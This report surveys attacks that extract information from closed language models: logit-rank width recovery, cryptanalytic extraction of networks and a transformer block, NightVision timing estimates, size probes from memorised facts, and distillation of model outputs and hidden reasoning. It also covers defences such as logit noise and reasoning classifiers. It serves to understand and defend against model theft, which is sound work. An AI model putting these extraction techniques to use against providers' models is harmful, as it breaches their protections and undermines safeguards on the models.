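Finlayson and colleagues had no such confirmation for the version of gpt-3.5-turbo they studied in February 2024. They collected almost 6,000 full outputs and found that the singular values dropped somewhere between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They still estimated the width at about 4,096, reasoning that widths are traditionally powers of two and that faulty outputs could only make the width look larger than it was. For example, if 504 outputs had been corrupted, a width of 4,096 would have appeared to be 4,600.

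The first part of this argument is weak. GPT-2 XL has a width of 1,600, two of the LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656, and Carlini's team found that OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which is 3 × 512. A width of 4,608, or 9 × 512, would fit the raw measurement without any corrupted outputs. The method had recovered the exact widths of small Pythia models, so a measurement between 4,600 and 4,650 deserves at least as much weight as the appeal to tradition. The public has an approximate upper limit and a plausible guess for gpt-3.5-turbo's width, while OpenAI and a few researchers know the exact widths of two related versions. Disclosing the model's exact width would therefore still tell most people something new.

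A model's width is also only a rough guide to its total size. Finlayson and colleagues guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo had about 7 billion active parameters, because most known transformers with a width of 4,096 are about that large. They added that the total could be much higher if the model was a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its weights for each token.

### Why the method stops after one layer

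The last layer's share of the weights shrinks as models grow, because most of the added weights are in earlier layers. The share is about 2% in LLaMA 7B and 0.4% in LLaMA 65B, whose last layer has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million.

An attacker who has recovered the last layer can't recover the layer before it in the same way. The rank argument works because the logits are a linear function of $h$, so adding two internal vectors adds their outputs. This doesn't hold for the layers that produce $h$, which are nonlinear. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way past this and did not expect anyone to steal an entire production transformer exactly. Finlayson and colleagues thought knowing a model's width would not help a competitor improve its own model.

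There was already another line of research on recovering nonlinear layers, but in 2024 it applied only to small networks. Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why its methods could not handle production language models:

- Customers submit tokens, whereas the methods need to make tiny changes to numerical inputs.
- Language models mostly use other activation functions than ReLU.
- They contain components such as attention and normalisation that the methods couldn't deal with.
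- They are orders of magnitude larger than any network that researchers had extracted.
- Their APIs return numbers with limited precision.

Researchers have since made progress on most of these, though not on production models.

### Extracting small networks completely

The older methods rely on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. Consider a network with a single unit, $f(x) = 5\,\text{ReLU}(2x - 6)$. Its output is zero until $x$ reaches 3 and then rises with a slope of 10. An attacker who finds the bend and measures the slope on either side learns where the unit switches on and how strongly it affects the output. As with any ReLU unit, the attacker can't determine its scaling, because the two weights could be 5 and 2 or 1 and 10.

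In a network with many inputs, each first-layer unit bends the output along a flat surface. The direction perpendicular to that surface gives the unit's weights, apart from their scale and sign. To find the sign, the attacker has to determine on which side of the surface the unit is active. After doing this for every first-layer unit, the attacker can calculate the second layer's inputs and continue from there. Researchers call this cryptanalytic extraction because it resembles recovering a cipher's secret key from chosen inputs.

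Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, trace the approach to a 2020 paper by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov. The early attacks needed the network's numerical outputs, but Ito and colleagues recovered four trained image classifiers using only the final label, such as "dog" or "cat". Each classifier had four or six hidden layers of 16 units, and the attack found every unit except those that never or almost never switched on. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs, which were random noise rather than real images.

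The attack needed an enormous number of queries for such small networks. It took roughly 5 billion for each network with four hidden layers (about 13,500 parameters) and over 100 billion for each network with six (about 14,100 parameters). At an illustrative price of $1 per thousand queries, extracting each of the larger networks would have cost more than $100 million, while anyone could train a similar network from scratch for almost nothing. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the network's architecture and can submit any numbers as inputs, and that the network computes with high precision.

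Other experiments suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the type of network. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong et al., 2025) extended the approach to units that multiply negative numbers by a learned slope instead of replacing them with zero. The attack also worked with access to only the top few probabilities. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha et al., 2026) gave its attack privileged access to gradients, internal activations and even the target's parameters. On the largest network tested, the attack still recovered no units in the deepest hidden layer when the network used ReLU, but it recovered between 51 and 57 when the network used Leaky ReLU, which lets a small part of each negative number through. One likely reason is that a ReLU unit that is off passes on nothing, so it hides whatever lies behind it.

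As Biswas and colleagues point out, matching predictions don't show that an attack has recovered the weights. Ito and colleagues checked the weights separately, and their recovered weight vectors differed from the true ones by less than 0.00001 after rescaling.

### From small networks to a transformer block

In 2026, several teams adapted these ideas to the parts of a transformer. In January, *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied how to recover a single attention head, the component that sets how much each token draws on the others. The researchers described the setting as simplified and saw no immediate implications. By August, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) had presented a method for several heads working together.

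*Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) shows how an attacker can sometimes get around a nonlinear layer. For any number $a$,

$$\text{ReLU}(a) - \text{ReLU}(-a) = a$$

The difference $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-a)$ always equals $a$. For example, it is 3 − 0 if $a$ is 3, and 0 − 3 if $a$ is −3. In the paper's simple one-layer transformer, reversing the sign of every input vector leaves the attention weights unchanged and reverses the sign of everything that enters the ReLU units. Subtracting the two outputs cancels the nonlinearity and leaves only the attention part, which the attacker can recover first. But this requires the attacker to choose the input vectors. A customer of a language model can send the token "Paris", but no token has a vector that is minus that of "Paris".

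*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 2026) describes the largest extraction so far. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each consisting of an attention step followed by a feed-forward network. The attack starts with inputs that make the combined effect of all the attention heads easy to measure. It uses that measurement to recover the feed-forward network, then separates the heads, and finally adjusts all the parameters together to match the block's outputs. It works with both ReLU and SwiGLU, a common alternative in language models.

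The largest block tested had a width of 256, eight attention heads and about 1.05 million parameters. Extracting it took between 268,000 and 334,000 queries, or about one query for every three or four parameters. This is far fewer queries per parameter than Ito's attack used, but each query returned a vector of 256 numbers rather than a single label, so the attacker received at least 65 numbers per parameter. All 72 extractions succeeded, across five block sizes and four levels of numerical precision. The copy's outputs had negligible error in 64-bit arithmetic and at most 0.82% error in the least precise 16-bit format.

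The 16-bit results suggest that, at least for this kind of block, cryptanalytic attacks don't need high-precision arithmetic, which is a common objection to them. In November 2026, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* still described these attacks as dependent on high precision and on small or simple ReLU networks, and therefore inapplicable to its own larger 16-bit image models. Zheng and colleagues, whose paper is dated 3 December, used AI assistants to help with proofs, code and debugging, so such attacks may be getting easier to develop.

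The block they extracted is still far from a production model. It has less than one six-thousandth as many parameters as LLaMA 7B, its weights were random rather than trained, and it had no positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents the order of the tokens. The attacker also knew the architecture. Zheng and colleagues list extracting trained language models and several connected blocks among the open problems. They cite a concurrent attack by Lin and colleagues that recovers several layers, but only in small synthetic models, with 128-bit arithmetic and access to the final internal vectors at every position.

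Access to a block's inputs and outputs may be a harder obstacle than size. To apply the method to a block inside a deployed model, an attacker would have to choose the vectors that enter the block and read the ones that leave it. Through a permissive API, an attacker can obtain the vector that leaves the last block, but only after normalisation and in unknown coordinates. The vectors that enter that block come from all the blocks before it, and the attacker can influence them only by choosing tokens. Activations recorded on both sides of a block would supply some of the missing inputs and outputs, but the attacker still couldn't choose the inputs.

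## What can still be inferred after providers restricted their APIs

The attacks of early 2024 depended on two API features, log-probabilities and logit bias. Providers have since restricted both, though not for every model. Researchers can still estimate a model's width, depth and size from what remains, but much less precisely than the 2024 attacks measured width. The only remaining method that finds the width is very expensive.

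### What OpenAI and Google changed

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model", which describes the attack reported to OpenAI and Google, suggests several fixes. A provider could replace logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would still let customers block unwanted words. It could refuse requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. It could also limit the number of biased requests per prompt, but the limit would have to be unrelated to the model's width so that finding it wouldn't reveal the width. OpenAI made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped returning log-probabilities for the tokens in customers' prompts.

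Both companies made changes in 2024 that blocked the attack or raised its cost. Ellis and colleagues report that major providers removed or restricted logit bias. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) add in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* that the queries behind the attack no longer work on major models. Yet OpenAI's developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, still listed logit bias and log-probabilities in October 2026. Customers could request up to 20 log-probabilities at each position, up from five in early 2024, and could set biases in the same range as before. According to the page, support varies by model, but there is no explanation of whether a bias still changes the reported log-probabilities, as the 2024 attack required.

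According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities from its newest models only if they set reasoning effort to "none", which makes the model answer without first working through the problem. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so customers can't get log-probabilities from those two. In spring 2026, developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got log-probabilities from models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning off, though most of these models returned an error when asked for two or more alternatives.

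Google first expanded access to log-probabilities and then withdrew it for newer models. In July 2025, more than a year after the attack became public, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for developers. Users in the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later found that Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had begun to reject requests for them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug. The reply was that this was intended and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. It gave no reason, so Google may have had motives other than security. It also left open what Gemini 4 returns. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log-probabilities for J_Kvt, although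 a user in the earlier thread had seen them disappear from 2.5 as well.

An attacker who targets GPT-6 Astra or a Gemini 3 model gets only text and response times, while some cheaper models still return log-probabilities.

### Width from one log-probability at a time

Ellis and colleagues published an attack called NightVision in July 2026. It assumes an API that returns the log-probability of each token the model produces, but not those of alternative tokens, and that doesn't allow logit bias. The rank calculation from 2024 still works on such data, but only if every prompt has a score for the same set of tokens. Without logit bias, the attacker sees a token's score only when the model produces that token.

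Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and the attacker sends each of two prompts many times. The first prompt produces tokens 1, 2, 4 and 5 at least once, and the second produces 1, 3, 4 and 5. Only tokens 1, 4 and 5 have scores for both prompts, so they form the "common set". The attack needs a common set larger than the model's width, which is thousands of tokens for a typical language model. NightVision therefore uses strings so unfamiliar that the model spreads its probability over much of the vocabulary. "The capital of France is" would be a poor prompt because the model would nearly always answer "Paris".

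This takes a very large number of calls. In an ideal case where all tokens are equally likely, the number of calls grows roughly as

$$|V| \, D \ln D,$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $D$ is the number of prompts, which has to be at least the width. For a vocabulary of 128,256 and a width of 4,096, that is roughly 4 billion calls. Doubling the width slightly more than doubles the number.

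Rounding also makes the width harder to recover. Models usually compute in low precision, and in NightVision's data this blurs the sharp drop in singular values that revealed the width in 2024, so the values shrink gradually instead. NightVision looks for the bend in this curve and rounds the result up to a multiple of 128, because most models have such widths. An "exact" answer therefore means the right multiple of 128. The method could never be exact for the narrowest model tested, because its width, 576, is not a multiple of 128.

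They tested 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters. The average error in the estimated width was 23%, though the estimate was exact for four models and within 10% for twelve. Mixture-of-experts models were easier, with an average error of 9%. Dense models use all their weights for every token, and for the hardest of these the error was between 49% and 64%. The researchers suspect that they collected too few samples for these models, in which case the method can give only a minimum width. For Llama 3.1 8B, even their largest budget of about 800 billion tokens was too small.

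Nobody has shown that NightVision works on a production frontier model. The widest model it was tested on is half as wide as LLaMA 65B, which dates from 2023. Some APIs may also return too little information for the attack. A developer in the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* wrote that OpenAI had been hiding the log-probabilities of chosen tokens that were not among the 20 most likely. If that is right, an attacker can get at most 20 scores from each prompt, however often they repeat it, and the common set can never be large enough.

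### Depth and size from response times

NightVision estimates depth by timing the model. Before a model can produce the first token of its answer, it has to process the whole prompt. Its attention steps compare each token with the others, so for very long prompts the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. The work also grows in proportion to the depth and the width. Ellis and colleagues approximate the response time as

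$$T \approx \beta L \ell^2 d + \alpha,$$

where $L$ is the depth, $\ell$ is the number of tokens in the prompt and $d$ is the width. The constant $\beta$ depends mainly on the hardware and software, and $\alpha$ is a fixed delay. The attacker finds both constants by timing open models of known depth and width, and can then solve for the depth of the closed model:

$$L \approx \frac{T - \alpha}{\beta \ell^2 d}$$

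Suppose the fixed delay is 0.5 seconds, and an open model with 32 layers takes 4.5 seconds to answer a long prompt. A closed model of the same width, on the same hardware, takes 6.5 seconds. Without the fixed delay, the times are 4 and 6 seconds, so the closed model has about 32 × 6/4 = 48 layers. (These numbers are invented.)

An attacker can infer only the product of a model's depth and width from its response times. If their estimate of the width is 20% too low, their estimate of the depth will be 25% too high.

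With both numbers, the attacker can estimate the total number of parameters. The formula assumes a dense transformer in the style of LLaMA:

$$P = 2|V|d + L\left(2 + 2r_{\text{kv}} + 3r_{\text{ff}}\right)d^2 + (2L+1)d$$

The first term counts the weights in the table that turns tokens into vectors and in the output projection matrix. The second counts the attention and feed-forward weights in every layer. The third counts the normalisation weights and is negligible. Here $r_{\text{kv}}$ is the number of key-value heads divided by the number of attention heads, and $r_{\text{ff}}$ is the feed-forward width divided by the model width.

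The default ratios are 1/4 and 3.5, taken from LLaMA 3 8B, so the bracket equals 2 + 0.5 + 10.5 = 13. For a width of 4,096, a depth of 32 and a vocabulary of 128,256, the terms are:

- token table and output matrix: 2 × 128,256 × 4,096 ≈ 1.05 billion
- layers: 32 × 13 × 4,096² ≈ 6.98 billion
- normalisation: 65 × 4,096 ≈ 0.0003 billion

The total is about 8.03 billion. If the attacker had estimated the width 20% too low and therefore the depth 25% too high, the two errors would partly cancel, and the formula would give about 6.4 billion, which is also 20% too low.

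For models with more than 3 billion parameters, the average error in depth and total size was about 53%, assuming the attacker knows the true width. When the researchers used their own estimates of the width, with a budget of about 800 billion tokens, the average errors were about 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for total size. Oddly, the depth estimates were more accurate with an estimated width than with the true one, which may have happened because widths that were too low offset a tendency to underestimate depth. For models below 3 billion parameters, the errors were often over 100%.

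The errors would probably be larger for a commercial service. The researchers ran the models on their own machines, whereas a provider may split a model across many chips and process several customers' requests together. Even among open models, the Qwen 3.5 family needed a different value of $\beta$ from the rest. The researchers also looked up each model's actual ratios for the size formula where they could, which nobody can do for a closed model. If the model reasons before it answers, the response time also includes the time spent reasoning.

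### What NightVision costs

Ellis and colleagues typically needed 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million. At 40 tokens per call, that is about 10 billion calls. An attacker making 1,000 calls per second would need almost four months, giving the provider plenty of time to notice.

Frontier models cost more than $1 per million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, the same calls would cost over $4 million. GPT-6 Astra doesn't return the log-probabilities that the attack needs, but the figure is a rough estimate of the cost of attacking a similarly priced model that does.

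The researchers calculate that NightVision needs 12 to 190 times as many tokens as a slow version of the 2024 method, which sees only the top log-probability and recovers the score of every token in the vocabulary. Attackers in 2024 could see five log-probabilities at once and could skip most of the vocabulary when they only wanted the model's width. The true difference in tokens needed is therefore larger, and NightVision's estimate is also less accurate.

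Finding the width accounts for almost all of the cost. The timing measurements take only 10 million tokens, or $10 at the illustrative price, and collecting more hardly improves the result. Someone who already knew the width from a publication could start with the timing measurements.

### Estimating size from what a model remembers

Other methods need only the text of a model's answers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) measured how many obscure facts a model can recall. A model can't work out the year a small museum opened as it would the answer to an arithmetic problem, so it has to store that fact in its weights. Earlier research suggests that language models store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so the number of facts a model can recall implies a minimum parameter count.

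Li first published the method in April 2026 and has since revised it. The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty, and Li gave it to 201 models. For 93 open models of known size, the share of correct answers $A$ rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters:

$$A \approx 0.159 \log_{10} N + c,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $c$ is a constant. Reading the formula backwards gives an estimate of size from a score. Small differences in the score matter a great deal, because five extra percentage points double the estimate.

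Questions about obscure facts are better than most benchmarks for estimating a model's size. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, open models of any given size have improved by about two percentage points a month, so a recent small model can score as well as an older large one. Li found no clear trend of this kind on questions about obscure facts.

When Li estimated the size of each open model using only the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the truth. The 90% range is a factor of 3.2 in either direction, so for an estimate of 1 trillion parameters it runs from about 310 billion to 3.2 trillion. Above 1 trillion the estimates are even less certain, because only two of the open models are that large.

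Li treats the results for models that often refuse as lower bounds, because the method counts a refusal the same as not knowing the answer. With reasoning off, the estimate for Claude Opus fell from about 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals, not smaller models. But the method can also overestimate, so no single estimate is a guaranteed minimum. It put Nemotron-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, at about 490 billion.

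Wrong answers can also indicate whether two models share weights. Models that do often produce the same false answer to an obscure question, while independently trained models almost never do. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 gave the same wrong answer to eight of the nine questions that both got wrong, which fits Anthropic's description of 4.1 as an update to the earlier model. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 rarely gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that OpenAI had retrained the model or changed it substantially. This evidence is weak because the numbers of shared errors are small, but it means that competitors can learn something about a developer's training decisions from text alone.

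Nikolić, in May 2026, used famous texts instead of obscure facts. Nearly every language model has seen *Alice in Wonderland* during training, but larger models have memorised more of it. The method gives a model short fragments from 37 such texts and checks how often it predicts the next word. It combines the results into a single score $z$ and converts that into a size in billions of parameters:

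$$\hat{N} = 41.18 \, e^{0.62 z}$$

This takes 123,000 prompts but only a few million tokens, which would cost a few dollars at the illustrative price. In tests on 19 dense open models, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size, so Nikolić halves the estimate to get a lower bound. A second test checks whether the model predicts significantly better than a dense model of known size, and the final bound is the higher of the two.

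Halving the estimate matters most for mixture-of-experts models. Such a model uses only part of its weights for each word, so it should remember no more than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, and usually less. The lower bounds were correct for all 16 open models of this type, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. One model with 176 billion parameters had an estimate of 302 billion before halving, so the argument about memory alone would not have kept its bound below its true size.

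The two methods give very different numbers for the same closed models:

| Model | Li's estimate (90% range) | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion (0.7 to 6.9 trillion) | 111 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion (0.5 to 5.1 trillion) | 433 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion (0.3 to 3.4 trillion) | 111 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 770 billion (240 billion to 2.5 trillion) | 405 billion |

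None of the lower bounds contradicts Li's ranges, but the methods disagree about whether GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6 is larger. Li's estimate is higher for GPT-4.1, while Nikolić's lower bound for GPT-4.1 is only about a quarter of the one for Claude Opus 4.6. A competitor could use these methods to tell a model with tens of billions of parameters from one with trillions, but not to compare the sizes of two flagship models with any confidence.

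Nikolić's method also requires the attacker to turn reasoning off, since a model that can think first might predict more words correctly than its size alone would allow. This requirement rules out GPT-6 Astra. A provider could defeat the method by training its model to forget famous texts, which would make the estimate too low.

### Defences that disturb the logits

A provider that wants to keep offering log-probabilities could alter them to hide the width. Boyle and colleagues tried this on Mistral-7B, an open model with a width of 4,096, and found that several obvious approaches fail:

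- If the provider adds the same noise to every prompt's logits, the rank barely changes.
- If it adds fresh noise to every answer, the attacker can repeat each prompt and average the results. About 40 repetitions were enough.
- If it multiplies the logits by random factors, the width remains visible even when the factors are large enough to ruin the model's answers.
- If it sorts the noise so that the likeliest tokens stay the likeliest, the sorted noise itself reveals the width, because the order of the tokens depends on the model's internal vector.

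The researchers borrowed their solution from watermarking, which marks a model's text by shifting its token scores in a secret pattern. They use a secret key to calculate the noise from the model's final internal vector. The same prompt always gets the same noise, so an attacker can't remove it by repeating the prompt and averaging the results, and different prompts get different noise. They use this vector because if the noise depended only on the last few tokens of the prompt, an attacker could end every prompt with the same words and get the same noise each time.

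Adding this noise directly to the logits hid the width but lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from 57.8% to between 44.8% and 55.3%, depending on the strength of the noise. The best version first applies the softplus function, $\ln(1 + e^x)$, to a rescaled copy of each logit. This preserves the order of the tokens but breaks the linear relationship that the attack relies on. An attacker could undo this step if it were the only defence, so the provider then adds noise from a bell curve. With both steps, accuracy was 56.6%, only 1.2 percentage points lower than without the defence, and none of the attacks that the researchers tried could find the width.

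However, the defence makes the log-probabilities much less useful. It kept 94% of the 50 most likely tokens but moved about half of the total probability to different tokens, which would mislead a customer who wanted to know how confident the model was. Many customers might find this no better than having no log-probabilities. The researchers also assumed an attacker with access to all the logits and did not test the defence against NightVision. The defence does not protect against methods that rely on response times or on what a model has memorised.

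### The baseline has a date

The table compares the cost of learning three facts about a closed model through different APIs, again assuming $1 per million tokens for the newer methods:

| Secret | API of early 2024 | One log-probability per token | Only text and response times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | exact, for $200 to $800 (GPT-3.5) | typically within 30%, for $400,000 | no method tested |
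| Depth | not recovered | average error about 50%, for another $10 | possible only with a known width |
| Total size | a guess based on the width | average error of 50% to 65% | within a factor of about 3, for a few dollars |

A model's width has become much harder to learn, but its total size is now easy to estimate roughly. A developer who revealed that a model had "about a trillion parameters" would tell competitors little that they couldn't find out in an afternoon. Revealing the exact width would give away more, because competitors may be unable to learn it from the API at all.

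Prices could also fall again, because tokens may become cheaper and Ellis and colleagues think that more efficient attacks than theirs may exist. But some secrets will stop being available through APIs at any price. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the date for shutting down gpt-3.5-turbo, the model whose width Finlayson and colleagues estimated in 2024. Once a provider has shut a model down, nobody can query it, so only people who saved enough of its outputs or can read its width in a publication can learn it, although competitors may no longer care by then.

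## Copying a model's abilities by training on its answers

A company that wants a model as good at programming as Claude can send Claude many programming problems, save the answers, and train its own model to produce similar ones. This is called distillation, and it copies a model's behaviour without recovering any of its weights. Knowing only a model's width or size doesn't give a rival any of the model's abilities. Developers also have legitimate uses for distillation. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers.

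### Training a student on a teacher

Researchers call the original model the teacher and the copy the student. Suppose the teacher has answered a question about France with "The capital is Paris". The student reads the question and the words "The capital is", and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the student's weights so that "Paris" becomes more likely. If $q_i$ is the $i$-th question and $y_{i,t}$ is token number $t$ of the teacher's answer, training minimises

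$$L = -\sum_i \sum_t \log p_S(y_{i,t} \mid q_i, y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,t-1}),$$

where $p_S$ is the student's probability. A token to which the student gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to this total, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11.

The method needs only the text of the model's answers, not log-probabilities, and the student model can have any width and depth. A provider can remove logit bias from its API, but it would have to close the service to stop returning answers.

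For a competitor, distillation is therefore often a more relevant baseline than the attacks on the last layer. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that American companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights from theft and that distillation gets around this protection.

Distillation has limits, though. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computing power it has for training. The copier also doesn't learn how the developer built the teacher, so it has to start again when a better teacher appears. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model, the Chinese company MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A rival that had learned one of Anthropic's training methods could have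 kept using it without sending any more queries.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its reply). It linked the campaigns to the laboratories using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. The campaigns concentrated on coding, tool use and agentic reasoning, in which a model carries out a task over many steps.

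Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) followed in September with accusations against seven Chinese laboratories and much larger numbers:

| Company | February account | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
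| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days |

The seventh company, SenseTime, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

These counts only roughly indicate how much training data the companies obtained. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the replies as coming from their own models. It says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges, so some may never have been used for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected.

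The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a stronger claim the same month in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it.

The advisory's dates for DeepSeek are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek kept updating them, but then their end date is wrong. The accusation may still be true, but the error is a reason not to rely on the advisory for details.

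OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September 2026, describes a smaller operation aimed at its models' hidden reasoning. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users over two days in July. When OpenAI stopped the campaign three days later, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence for the link.

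Much less is on record from the accused. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article includes no reply, and Anthropic's February account includes no response from the three laboratories it names. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that the Chinese government threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. That threat concerns policy and doesn't settle whether the campaigns took place. The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic uses its February account to argue for controls on exporting advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported.

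### How much the student gains

If the companies ran these campaigns, they evidently thought the answers were worth having. It is much harder to say how much their models improved.

The accusers disagree, at least in emphasis, about how much distillation contributed. The agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and say that it significantly reduces development time and cost, but the advisory's summary of these savings gives no figures. Anthropic attributes the laboratories' progress to distillation "in significant part". An analysis in Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, concludes only that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". If distillation accounted for a third of the progress, all three statements could be true, but the agencies' would be a serious exaggeration.

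Calculating the marginal leakage would settle the matter. This means training the same student twice with the same computing power, once on the teacher's answers and once on the best data available elsewhere, and subtracting the second result from the first. Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. The student's abilities in biology and hacking also improved, even when few of the exchanges concerned those subjects. The report gives no scores for these experiments, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was or what Anthropic compared the student with.

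*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an independent benchmark, tested six distillation methods with an open 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the teacher and an 8-billion-parameter one as the student. With 1,000 queries each, the best methods produced students that averaged about 61% on six standard tests. These methods included the simplest, SeqKD, which just trains the student on the teacher's answers. Two methods with more elaborate training scored 57% and 56%.

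The researchers then varied the number of queries for four of the methods from 100 to 10,000. As the number grew, SeqKD's accuracy hardly changed, another method improved slightly, and the other two became less accurate.

The benchmark provides little evidence of what a competent laboratory could do with 150 million exchanges. Its largest run used less than a thousandth of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February account, and the student model had already been trained extensively by Meta. The main results also omit the student's scores before distillation, so they rank the methods without showing how much any of them helped. But they show that the number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a copier gains, because what the copier asks and how it uses the answers can matter more.

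The NightVision attack typically needs 400 billion tokens to estimate one model's width. The three campaigns Anthropic described in February together used fewer tokens than that, unless their exchanges averaged more than 25,000 tokens. So a rival could collect a large set of training data for less than it would cost to measure the width, and distillation doesn't require knowing the width.

### Why developers hide the model's reasoning

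Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can run to thousands of words and include abandoned attempts and corrections. OpenAI calls the hidden version "protected reasoning" and describes it as the model's internal record of working through a task. Customers may see a summary of it, or only the answer.

Developers hide a model's reasoning partly because it helps people copy the model. Suppose a student model is being trained to fix bugs in large programs, and the teacher model's answer to one bug is a change to a single line. Training on that answer gives the student the correct line, but not the method the teacher used to find it among thousands of others. The reasoning might show that the teacher first considered the date format, ruled it out with a test, and then checked the time zone. A student that learns to produce such text can use the same procedure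 on the next bug.

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained student models on reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The student trained on the full reasoning solved 80.4% of the problems and the one trained on summaries solved 71.8%, a difference of 43 problems.

This is close to a direct measurement of marginal leakage. The disclosure $e$ is the full reasoning, the baseline is what customers already get, and the gain is 8.6 percentage points. The result would be more convincing if the paper gave the student's score before training, its score when trained on answers alone, and the number of examples in each set. Full reasoning is also longer than a summary, so part of the gain may come from having more text to train on. Still, few of a closed model's internals have any published measurement of how much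 they would help someone copy it.

The result doesn't carry over directly to interpretability research. Hidden reasoning is valuable to a copier because it is text that the student can learn to write. A circuit diagram isn't text of this kind, so it could only help a copier in some other way, such as by suggesting a better design or training method.

Both companies now give reasoning special protection. Anthropic has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) has a section on why exact reasoning traces need protection for cyber safety, and uses resistance to reasoning extraction as a measure of progress.

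### What a 90 to 99 percent reduction means

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported "early evidence" that new defences had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. It describes three layers of defence. Anthropic restricted what new API accounts can do with Claude's saved reasoning. It added classifiers that block attempts to extract the reasoning and block fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits and have to pay for blocked requests. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts.

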